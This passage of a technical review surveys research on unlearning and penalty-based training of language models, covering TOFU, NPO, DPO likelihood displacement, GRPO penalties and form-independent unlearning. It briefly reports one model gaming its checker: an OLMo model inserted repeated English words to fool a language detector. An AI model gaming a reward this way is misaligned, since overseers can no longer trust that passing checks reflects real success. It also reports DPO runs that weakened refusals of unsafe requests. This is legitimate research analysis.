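The opposite result comes from TOFU, a benchmark for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Because these authors don't exist, no model can have learned about them earlier. Developers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. They compare the result with a fresh copy of the model trained only on the remaining pairs. This retrained copy behaves as the unlearned model ideally should.

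By the time the penalties start, the model has nearly memorised the answers. The answer about Hsiao's language starts with a length-adjusted score of 0.98, and a 15-token answer with that score has a probability of about 0.74. The penalised answer is therefore the model's most likely output at that point, and other wordings of the same fact are probably the next most likely.

For each question in the 10 per cent forget set, Li and colleagues collected a range of answers from the model before unlearning, using beam search, which repeatedly extends the most probable partial answers. They sorted these by probability into a top 20 per cent, a middle 40 per cent and a bottom 40 per cent. A language model judged the top band closest in meaning to the original answers. They then tracked the log-probability of each band during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely answers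 gained probability as the original answer lost it. The gain lasted under NPO, whose penalty fades, but was temporary under gradient ascent, because the continuing penalties eventually wrecked the model.

The replies changed accordingly. After NPO, they were almost as close in meaning to the original answers as the likeliest band had been, and much closer than the retrained model's replies. This second comparison matters because some answers are easy to guess. A model that had never heard of Hsiao could still reply, "She mainly writes in English." Other replies are harder to explain as guesses. When asked for another book by the invented author Xin Lee Williams, the model still named *The Village That Vanished* after NPO had penalised that answer.

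The judge's ratings need some caution because the printed instructions define a similarity rating of 5 as both success and identical meaning, although successful unlearning should make the meanings differ. The order of the bands is still plausible, and the printed replies support it, but small differences in the ratings may not mean much.

A larger problem is that the most likely answers were also the closest in meaning, so either property could explain why they gained probability. The theory suggests that their high probability was the reason, since shared features should have made them less likely. To check this, Li and colleagues would have needed answers that were likely but wrong, such as a language that Hsiao didn't write in but to which the model gave a fairly high probability.

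### Penalising the paraphrases as well

If probability moves from the penalised answer to the model's next most likely outputs, the obvious remedy is to penalise those too. Li and colleagues call their version bootstrapping, because the model supplies the extra targets. Their token-level method, BS-T, spreads the penalty at each position over the original token and the $k$ tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability. Their answer-level method, BS-S, samples several high-confidence answers from the model and adds them to the forget set.

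In their measurements, the log-probabilities of the original answer and of its likely alternatives fell together throughout training with both remedies, which had not happened with NPO. The overall scores for Llama 3.1 8B in the table combine forgetting with preserved ability, and the forgetting part includes the probability of paraphrased answers. Every unlearning method in the table also trained on the retain set. GradDiff is gradient ascent with that addition.

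| Overall score on TOFU (higher is better) | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| BS-T | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Retrained model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The remedies helped most at 5 per cent and made almost no difference at 10 per cent, where NPO was already close to the retrained model. Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner test at 10 per cent, keeping the loss the same and adding only the sampled answers. Gradient ascent improved only from 0.50 to 0.52 and NPO stayed at 0.63, even though NPO's main weakness was supposed to be that it makes paraphrases more likely.

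There is also a puzzle about why BS-T should work at all. Let $m$ be the total probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens and $\lambda$ the share of the penalty that BS-T moves to them. For any of these tokens other than the original one, a step changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{m}\right).$$

Gradient ascent pushes each alternative up by $\eta\,\pi_v$. BS-T weakens that push, but reverses it only if $\lambda$ is larger than $m$. The best setting for the 8B model was $\lambda = 0.2$ with $k = 10$, and the ten most likely tokens usually hold far more than a fifth of the probability, so BS-T usually still pushes the alternatives up. When those tokens hold nearly all of the probability, the push on the original token also shrinks by 20 per cent, and BS-T is gradient ascent with a smaller step. This happens because an equal penalty on every output, weighted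 by the output's probability, cancels out, which is also why reinforcement learning can subtract a baseline.

The formula leaves out temperature, an optional setting in Li and colleagues' method that makes the model's probabilities flatter or sharper. It also describes single positions, and a model partway through unlearning may be less certain than it was at the start. Either could explain the measured fall in likely alternatives. BS-S is less affected because the confident answers it draws are more concentrated on the model's most likely outputs than ordinary samples would be, so the penalties don't cancel.

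The replies show the drawbacks of the remedies. Asked about Hsiao's language, a small Llama model trained with BS-T answered fluently but falsely that she writes mostly in a Taiwanese dialect. The BS-S model avoided naming a language, but its sentence became incoherent halfway through. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, both remedies reduced the scores for verbatim text and for knowledge of the books to zero. The retrained model, which never trained on the books, scored 0.14 and 0.30, so the penalty removed more than the books had taught. Performance on retained material also dropped from 0.69 to 0.39. The balance between forgetting and retention was better on a test of hazardous knowledge. BS-S and NPO both reduced accuracy on biology questions almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but BS-S kept 54 per cent on a general knowledge test and NPO only 44.

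### Why the experiments disagree

| | He and Glass | Ren and Sutherland | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised text | Insult, after a message chosen to provoke it | Rejected answer from a public collection | Memorised answer |
| Rewordings tested | Written by hand, often with the same key words | Written by ChatGPT | The model's own likely answers |
| Method | Gradient ascent with rewards for normal dialogue | DPO | Gradient ascent and NPO |
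| Effect on rewordings | Fewer hits | Log-probability fell | Likeliest ones rose, at least at first |

The length of training can't be the main reason the results differ. Ren and Sutherland trained for eight epochs and Li and colleagues for ten, so each penalised answer received a similar number of penalties, although the learning rates differed. More importantly, the results differ early in training. Li and colleagues saw the probability of likely answers rise from the start, while Ren and Sutherland report that the probability of the rewordings they tracked never rose during DPO.

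The number of steps within a run matters a great deal. Under gradient ascent, the same likely answers first became more likely and then less likely, with the same model, data and loss. The comparison with NPO is nearly as well controlled, and it suggests that a fading penalty prevents the later collapse but not the early rise. *Gradient-Gated DPO* presents its weaker penalty on extremely improbable answers as a way to keep useful penalties and avoid destructive ones. This might well prevent a collapse, but it would not stop paraphrases from becoming more likely while the penalised answer is still likely.

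Whether the penalised text was on-policy or off-policy doesn't seem to explain the difference by itself. The answers in TOFU, which GPT-4 wrote, and the rejected answers in Ren and Sutherland's experiment were all off-policy, yet the probabilities of their rewordings moved in opposite directions. The TOFU answers had become likely through memorisation, which suggests that origin matters mainly through its effect on the text's probability. This comparison isn't a direct test, because none of the three groups applied on-policy and off-policy penalties to the same model and compared the same paraphrases. Ren and Sutherland left out on-policy DPO because its answers change every round, which makes it hard to follow with a fixed set of texts.

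A second experiment by He and Glass comes closest to an on-policy test. They penalised any reply that their models were giving too often. The most common reply on Switchboard fell from 37 per cent of all replies to 10 per cent. In the printed samples, replies like "i think it was", which are not rewordings of "i do n't know", replaced it. However, any rewording that became common would have received penalties too, much as in BS-S, and the measure counted only identical strings.

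The remaining factor, the starting probabilities, explains the conflict best. In the three-answer example from the previous section, suppose P and its paraphrase Q have a cosine of 0.7. If P is an unlikely answer with a probability of 0.05, while Q has 0.25 and the unrelated answer R has 0.7, a penalty on P changes the log-probability of Q by $-0.76\eta$. If P is instead a memorised answer with a probability of 0.74, while Q has 0.16 and R has 0.10, the same penalty changes the log-probability of Q by $+0.08\eta$, even though P and Q are as similar as before. The log-probability of R rises more, by $0.20\eta$, so Q's similarity to P still limits its rise.

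Ren and Sutherland varied the starting point. In a copy of Qwen1.5 that had first been trained on the rejected answers too, the likelihood of the rewordings still fell during DPO, but more slowly. When they lengthened the supervised stage on preferred answers from one epoch to ten, everything fell faster. Both results agree with the theory, but each change altered several things at once. Training on the rejected answers should also make their rewordings more likely, and a longer supervised stage makes the model's predictions more concentrated as well as making the rejected answers less likely. In TOFU, a rewording is the model's next most likely answer, and neither change produced that situation. Ren and Sutherland also collected the untuned model's reply to each prompt, which would have come closer, but their DPO results don't report it separately.

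DPO also rewards a preferred answer, whereas gradient ascent and NPO have none. Nobody has isolated the effect of this reward, so part of the contrast between the experiments could come from the reward rather than from how likely the penalised answer was initially. Separating the two would require applying a penalty without a reward to a likely answer in one run and an unlikely answer in another. Both runs would measure the probabilities of likely paraphrases, unlikely paraphrases, and answers with a different meaning that match each group of paraphrases in probability.

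## Does penalising a bad answer also suppress good answers that resemble it?

It can. In preference training, a rewarded answer can still lose most of its probability because a similar answer is penalised. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, penalties on wrong solutions hold back right solutions that contain the same steps. But models that receive only penalties also get better at mathematics, so harm to good answers can't be the only effect of penalties.

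### Preferring "No" to "Never"

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and that gap can widen while both fall. A fall in the preferred answer's probability during this training is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can happen without limited model capacity, training with many examples at once, or a supervised stage before DPO, which were the explanations researchers had given.

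Their prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers, first with one epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens and then with DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
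|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other spellings of "sure" |

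Results were similar without the supervised stage, and also with a different preference loss.

Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, as when a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts to answer "Yes". In these runs, the similarity between the preferred and rejected answers had a clearer effect on where the probability went than on how much of it moved. When the rejected answer was the opposite of "Yes", Llama lost nearly all of its probability for "Yes", but that probability went to other spellings of "yes".

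The reward can't be what lowers the preferred token. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. By the first-order rule from the second section, one DPO step on a single pair changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle.$$

The first term comes from the reward and is never negative, so the preferred answer's probability falls only if the second term, from the penalty, is larger. This requires $g_l$ to be longer than $g_w$, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. Supervised training on the preferred answer makes this more likely, because as a token's probability approaches one, the gradient of its log-probability shrinks to zero and further rewards barely raise it.

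Nor can the squeezing effect explain the result. As the second section showed, an equally strong reward on the same prediction cancels the push towards the model's favourite token. Razin and colleagues explain the displacement by the tokens' vectors instead. Let $W_v$ be token $v$'s row in the output matrix and $h$ the hidden embedding of the text so far. The gap between the two log-probabilities is then $(W_w - W_l) \cdot h$, and training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. For any third token $v$,

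$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \propto W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l) + \text{a term that is the same for every } v.$$

"No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and the subtraction removes it. What remains can point towards "Yes".

Take a toy case with one coordinate, the strength of denial, where "Yes" has the value −1, "No" has 1 and "Never" has 2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference between them is −1, so training moves $h$ towards weaker denial. The logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by +1, −1 and −2 times the step size. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but if the starting probabilities were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the log-probability of "Yes" rises by 1.85 times the step size while that of "No" falls by 0.15 times the step size. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training also changes the rows of the output matrix directly, which helps "No". Still, Razin and colleagues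 often found that much of $W_w - W_l$ was at right angles to $W_w$, so tokens could gain without resembling the preferred one.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. The more closely the two answers' embeddings align, the more the preferred answer's probability tends to fall. Razin and colleagues built a score from this alignment to flag pairs likely to cause such a drop. *ACPO* (2026) describes the same effect in models that handle images and text, attributes it to the tokens the two answers share, and reduces it by scaling down the rejected answer's contribution to the comparison.

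### Penalising one refusal can weaken the others

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the preferred answers. If both or neither were refusals, a separate reward model chose between them.

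Llama and Gemma already refused most requests, so in over 70 per cent of pairs DPO rewarded one refusal and penalised another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. The training had no helpfulness goal, so the common trade-off between refusals and helpfulness doesn't explain the fall. The reward model's scoring of refusals doesn't explain it either, because choosing the preferred answer at random when both were of the same kind gave similar results.

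Two further runs make the cause less clear. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as expected if a penalty on one refusal spreads to others. But training only on pairs in which neither answer refused also lowered it. In those pairs, both the penalised answer and the rewarded one complied with an unsafe request. The drop in the full experiment may therefore come partly from the penalty on refusals spreading and partly from rewarding harmful answers.

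The problem didn't occur when the paired answers contrasted more clearly. With pairs of answers that many different models had written and people had labelled, the preferred answers gained probability and the refusal rate didn't drop. Adding an ordinary supervised reward for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but removing the pairs whose answers were most similar raised the refusal rate more.

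### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

When developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $q$ of a group of responses is right, the advantages from the first section become

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the rewards and penalties are equally strong in total. If six of eight responses are right, each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73, three times the penalty it would get if only two were right. The harshest penalties therefore fall on wrong answers to problems that the model usually solves. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so a correct first step in a wrong solution gets the same penalty as the mistake.

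In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how penalising wrong responses affects the right ones. They drew eight responses to each problem from models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. For each problem, they started from the same model, made a single GRPO update, and computed the average change in the log-probability of the right responses. They then repeated the update with all penalties set to zero.

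After a full GRPO update, which includes penalties for wrong answers, the right solutions to many of the problems became less likely in a small DeepSeek model and only slightly more likely in two Qwen models. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. Without the penalties, the gains were much larger, and several times larger for many of the problems where GRPO had raised the likelihood least. But in one of the Qwen models, some right solutions gained more with the penalties than without them.

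Where the right solutions gained least, the wrong ones were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. One problem in the paper is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution correctly lists the primes and describes their intersection with the odd numbers, but then leaves out 29 and answers 8 instead of 9, so most of what GRPO penalises in it is correct.

The first-order rule gives a rough condition for an actual fall. Suppose that all solutions have gradients of length one and that $N$ of the sampled solutions are right. Let $s_r$ be the average inner product between two right solutions' gradients, and $s_w$ the average between a right one and a wrong one. Because the advantages add up to zero, one GRPO step changes a right solution's log-probability in proportion to

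$$1 + (N-1)\,s_r - N s_w.$$

The 1 comes from the solution's own reward, the second term from the rewards for other right solutions, and the last from the penalties. If $s_w$ is positive, the penalties push the right solution's probability down, but it falls overall only if the solution resembles the wrong solutions clearly more than it resembles the other right ones. For example, with $N = 4$ and $s_r = 0.6$, $s_w$ has to exceed 0.7. This threshold is lower if the wrong solutions have longer gradients, which may happen if they contain more tokens or less likely ones. With $N = 1$, the expression reduces to the DPO case.

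To find the tokens responsible, Deng and colleagues compared each token of a wrong solution with every token in the right solutions. For each pair, they multiplied the inner product of the hidden embeddings by the inner product of the prediction errors, and they summed these products to get the wrong token's score. (A prediction error is the difference between the actual next token and the model's probabilities for the next token.) Each product equals the inner product of the two tokens' gradients with respect to the output matrix, so the score measures each token's contribution to one part of $s_w$. A token has a high score when the same uncertain choice appears in a similar context in the right solutions. In the example about primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" had high scores.

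The threshold for a high score depends on how strongly the correct solutions support one another, much as $s_w$ has to exceed $s_r$ above. Deng and colleagues removed the penalty from tokens above the threshold and repeated the single-update test. The correct solutions gained more than under GRPO on every problem. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only a little.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. In full training runs with softer penalties on these tokens, average scores on five mathematics tests rose by between 0.8 and 2.4 points over GRPO. The largest gain, from 33.9 to 36.3, was in a model with 3 billion parameters. But that whole gain came from six more problems solved on the two smallest tests, which have only 30 and 40 problems. On the three larger tests, the same model scored slightly worse on average than with GRPO. The evidence from log-probabilities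 that penalties hold back correct solutions is stronger than the evidence from test scores that softening the penalties improves a model. Deng and colleagues also trained one of the models without any penalties, and its average fell from 41.1 to 39.8, so even indiscriminate penalties did more good than harm for that model.

### Search agents that start correctly and end wrongly

A model that uses a search engine writes a query, reads the documents that come back, and then searches again or answers. If the final answer is wrong, training penalises everything the model wrote, including any good queries. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, where GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps.

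In the run described in most detail, the probability of correct responses at first stayed level while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability fell steadily while the reward kept rising. After that, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients became very large and training broke down. Single updates from different points in the run showed the same worsening. Between steps 120 and 140, an update meant to favour correct responses made them less likely for more than half of the tested questions.

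By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong responses began with a query that found the same documents as a right response. The probability of the first query also fell faster than that of the next stage. Deng and colleagues conclude that penalising good queries in wrong responses causes much of the decline.

Overlap alone doesn't fully explain this. By the same definition, every right response begins with a good query, and in each group the rewards are as strong as the penalties. Good queries should therefore gain on balance, even if 60 per cent of the wrong responses contain them. Deng and colleagues point to a second factor that could make the penalties outweigh the rewards: wrong responses with low probability under the model produce larger prediction errors and so stronger pushes. Because the documents a search engine returns don't resemble the model's own writing, whatever the model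 writes after them has a lower probability. As probabilities fall, the pushes get stronger, which makes the probabilities fall faster.

Their remedy adds an extra penalty whenever a response that GRPO doesn't penalise becomes less likely. It applies only to stages whose total log-probability fell, and only to the tokens in them that became less likely. With enough weight on this penalty, none of the four models collapsed. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average share of exact answers on seven question sets was 0.480, compared with 0.350 in the best published GRPO results from before the collapse. The remedy would probably steady training whatever had made correct responses less likely, so its success doesn't prove that shared queries were the cause.

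### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues, whose penalty-only result with Qwen3-4B appeared in the first section, ran a fuller comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They rewarded one copy only for its right solutions and penalised another only for its wrong ones, sampling eight new solutions per problem during training. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem and computed Pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

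| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, $k=1$ | MATH, $k=256$ | AIME 2025, $k=1$ | AIME 2025, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of their strength | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone raised the success rate of single attempts almost as much as GRPO did, without reducing the range of problems the model could solve, whereas rewards alone narrowed that range. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so each difference of 3.3 points at $k=256$ is a single problem, but the larger MATH test shows the same contrast between rewards and penalties.

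Zhu and colleagues explain this at the level of tokens. In their analysis, a penalty lowers the logit of a token with probability $\pi$ by $\pi(1-\pi)$ and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their own probabilities. Probability therefore moves to answers that were already fairly likely, some of which are right. The good parts of a wrong solution can also survive, because the push shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. It is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Grammar and routine steps that the model predicts with near certainty hardly change, however many wrong solutions contain them.

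Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas rewards for a right solution can continue until the model rarely produces any other. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they are spread, stayed close to its original level under penalties and fell quickly under rewards.

Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones have the same goal in theory. The probabilities of all the right and wrong answers to a problem add up to one, so lowering the total for the wrong ones raises the total for the right ones by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues' two objectives therefore have identical exact gradients. The differences in the table must come from how training estimates those gradients, with eight samples per problem, several updates per batch and limits on each update. A reward raises the probability of the right solutions the model happened to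 draw and takes probability from everything else, including right solutions it didn't draw. When a penalty lowers the probability of the wrong solutions it drew, other solutions can gain, including right ones it didn't draw.

### Where penalties alone fall short

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and performance declined when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of steps. Adding weak rewards prevented the decline. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three base models and found that the result depended on the model.

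On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, training with penalties alone improved the training reward, but less than training with both rewards and penalties. When allowed up to 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with penalties alone did about as well as the one trained with both. On a DeepSeek model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, training with only rewards or only penalties made reasoning worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated under penalties alone without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues suggest that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. With rewards alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working them out.

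They also found that doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties, so the ratio between the two mattered more than their absolute strength. Penalties twice as strong as rewards gave the best results on held-out problems. In *EAPO* (2026), a study of open-ended question answering, penalties at five times their normal weight gave the highest reward but made late training unstable.

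The effect of a penalty also depends on how likely the penalised token already was. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties on likely tokens raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. This agrees with the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the penalised output is already rare. Penalising a confident mistake spreads probability across other answers, while penalising a rare one mostly raises the probability of answers the model already favoured, whether or not they are correct.

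### Checks that can only reject

In some tasks, developers can trust penalties but not rewards. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, every program by Qwen3-4B that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21 per cent of those that passed. On a set of logic puzzles, 73 per cent of the answers that passed a check of the rules were wrong. Rewarding the model for passing would often teach it to make mistakes that the checks miss.

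Their method penalises rejected answers and never rewards accepted ones. It uses the loss from negative preference optimisation, which weakens the penalty as an answer becomes less likely. It then multiplies this loss by the share of answers in the group that passed the checks. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the penalties have a quarter of their full strength. If none pass, there is no update, because the group contains no sign of a better answer that could gain probability.

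| Qwen3-4B on CodeContests | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO, with passing the tests as the reward | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Penalties and weak rewards, after Zhu and colleagues | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| Penalties only, weighted by the share that passed | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

After training with the penalties, the model could solve far more problems when given many attempts, but a single attempt was only slightly more likely to succeed. On a second programming set, the success rate of single attempts fell slightly, from 26.0 to 25.3 per cent. GRPO did much better on single attempts in both cases, despite its unreliable rewards, so the penalised model would mainly suit a user who can test hundreds of programs. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had seen large gains on single attempts too, so the broad benefit there may be partly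 due to how often the model was already right.

Weighting the penalties by the share that passed worked better than leaving them unweighted, both on the training task and on other programming sets. The remaining weakness, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a penalty specifies what to avoid but not where the probability should go.

### Why good answers fall in some runs and rise in others

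The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular correct solutions in their exact wording, while Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers in any wording. Accuracy can rise even as each tracked solution becomes less likely, if other correct solutions gain enough probability. In the search agents, the reward kept rising for about 60 steps while the correct responses lost probability.

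*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GRPO, scored the tokens in right and wrong solutions by their effect on the probability of the sampled right ones. A small share of tokens had most of the effect. In wrong solutions, penalising some tokens made the right solutions less likely, while penalising others made them more likely. Giving more weight to tokens that made the right solutions more likely improved accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. Giving more weight to tokens that made them less likely improved Pass@$k$, because it left more probability for solutions the model hadn't yet drawn, so suppressing a known right solution is not always harmful.

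How the wrong answers are sampled also matters. When a model draws its own wrong answers and training penalises them in proportion to their current probabilities, the average update raises the total probability of right answers. Training on fixed preference pairs doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps penalising the same rejected answer however rare that answer has become. The refusal experiment shows that drawing the answers from the model isn't enough by itself. The model wrote both answers in each pair, but training then reused them, and most pairs didn't contrast refusing with complying. Even in GRPO, the guarantee holds only on average. *ANCORA* (2026) points out that a group contains only a few of the many possible wrong answers, so those few receive all of the penalty, and right answers that share features with them can become less probable.

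Similarity between good and bad answers matters less if the rewarded and penalised answers consistently differ in some other way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones, and accepted only correct answers in another language. A Qwen model learned to answer correctly in Chinese. The penalties removed the English but not the mathematical content that the English and Chinese solutions shared, because the rewards for the Chinese solutions protected that content. An OLMo model instead learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. In both cases the penalty acted on the feature that distinguished rejected answers from accepted ones. Two refusals, or two solutions that differ in one line, have little to distinguish them.

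The good answer's starting probability also affects whether a penalty on a similar answer lowers or raises it. A preferred answer that is already almost certain gains little from its own reward, so a penalty on a similar answer can lower its probability, as in the experiments with "No" and "Never". But if a model's most likely answers are wrong and the right ones are next most likely, penalising the wrong answers can raise the right ones. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) treats whole responses as separate items and finds that their logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities when penalties outweigh rewards. Likely answers then gain more than unlikely ones, whether they are right or wrong, and a wrong answer in which the model is very confident can gain even if it was itself penalised.

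## Does unlearning a fact in one wording remove it in other wordings and languages?

Unlearning a fact in one wording only partly removes it in other wordings and languages. Unlearning usually carries over to close rewordings of a question, as long as the answer keeps the same words. It carries over much less when the model has to choose a letter in a multiple-choice test, spell the answer out or give it in another language.

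The theory partly predicts this pattern. The part of an update that changes the output matrix makes the penalised tokens less likely in similar contexts, which should include a reworded question with the same answer. Suppressing an answer made of different tokens depends on the rest of the update. Shared meaning may help there, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### What a reworded question can show

If a model answers a reworded question better than chance, it still holds the fact. If it fails, the fact may be gone or just harder to elicit. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested whether paraphrased questions can tell these two cases apart. It compared models that had never learned the facts with models that had learned them and then gone through unlearning with their early layers frozen, which left whatever those layers held in place. Both kinds rarely answered correctly. Paraphrased questions separated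 them with a score of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Correct answers can also mislead, because some are as easy to guess as the one about Hsiao's language. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used three language models to write up to fifteen paraphrases of each question, and found that some got a correct answer when the original question no longer did. But it also notes that the TOFU benchmark includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether an invented author has received international recognition. A model never trained on information about the author would probably answer such a question correctly at least once in fifteen attempts.

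### The same fact in a different task

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, used four methods to try to remove facts about 200 famous people from two chat models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent and NPO penalised ordinary prose about each person. Rejection tuning and DPO used question-and-answer pairs. Rejection tuning rewarded replies like "I don't know", and DPO rewarded a refusal while penalising the model's original answer.

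Ye and colleagues then asked for the facts in four forms: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell character by character. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the sentences with blanks, and the spelling questions covered the same facts as the plain questions. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama3-8B, as a percentage of its value before unlearning. The last row is for their own method.

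| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 |
| Rejection tuning | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 |
| DPO | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 |
| Concept redirection | 71 | 60 | 24 | 29 |

Ye and colleagues use the term "form-dependent bias" for this dependence on the form of the training text, and distinguish two kinds of failure. In cross-task transfer failure, unlearning weakens as the task moves away from the format used in training. Rejection tuning and DPO, which trained on questions, worked best on plain questions, less well on blanks and hardly at all on multiple choice. In unseen token generalisation failure, unlearning weakens when the model has to answer with tokens that training never penalised. Gradient ascent and NPO did about equally well on questions and blanks, but much worse when the answer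 was the letter "A" or a string of single characters. A penalty acting mainly on the answer's tokens would produce this pattern.

The multiple-choice figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The prompt includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it, and guessing among four options would give it a probability of 25 per cent. If the questions had four options, gradient ascent removed about 31 per cent of the probability above chance, compared with 49 per cent for the blanks. Even by this measure, rejection tuning removed only 9 per cent.

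Some of the apparent forgetting also extended to people the models were meant to remember. Rejection tuning lowered the probability of correct answers to plain questions about them by 48 per cent, almost as much as for the targets, because the model had largely learned to refuse questions of that kind. In Mistral, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 per cent for the targets and by 72 per cent for everyone else, so most of that fall was general damage. Retraining these models without the 200 people would be hard, so the experiment can't show how close any method came to producing a model never trained on them. But the same models could still pick out the right answers, so much of the knowledge remained after all four methods.

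Even within one wording, a penalty may act on the wrong part of the answer. The answers in TOFU are full sentences that repeat the question before giving the key word, such as a name or place. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that standard unlearning mostly suppressed this repeated sentence pattern and left the key word largely intact.

### Redirecting the name instead of penalising the answer

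The method that Ye and colleagues propose, rank-one concept redirection, doesn't lower any particular answer. It changes how the model represents the person's name, on the reasoning that a fact can take endless forms but most of them mention its subject. The edit changes one weight matrix $W$ in an early layer. They first average the layer's internal activation $k_f$ at the end of the name over five sentences. They then choose another concept, for example Donald Trump in place of Stephen King, and solve for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ such that

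$$\hat{W} k_f \approx v_f + (h_t - h_f).$$

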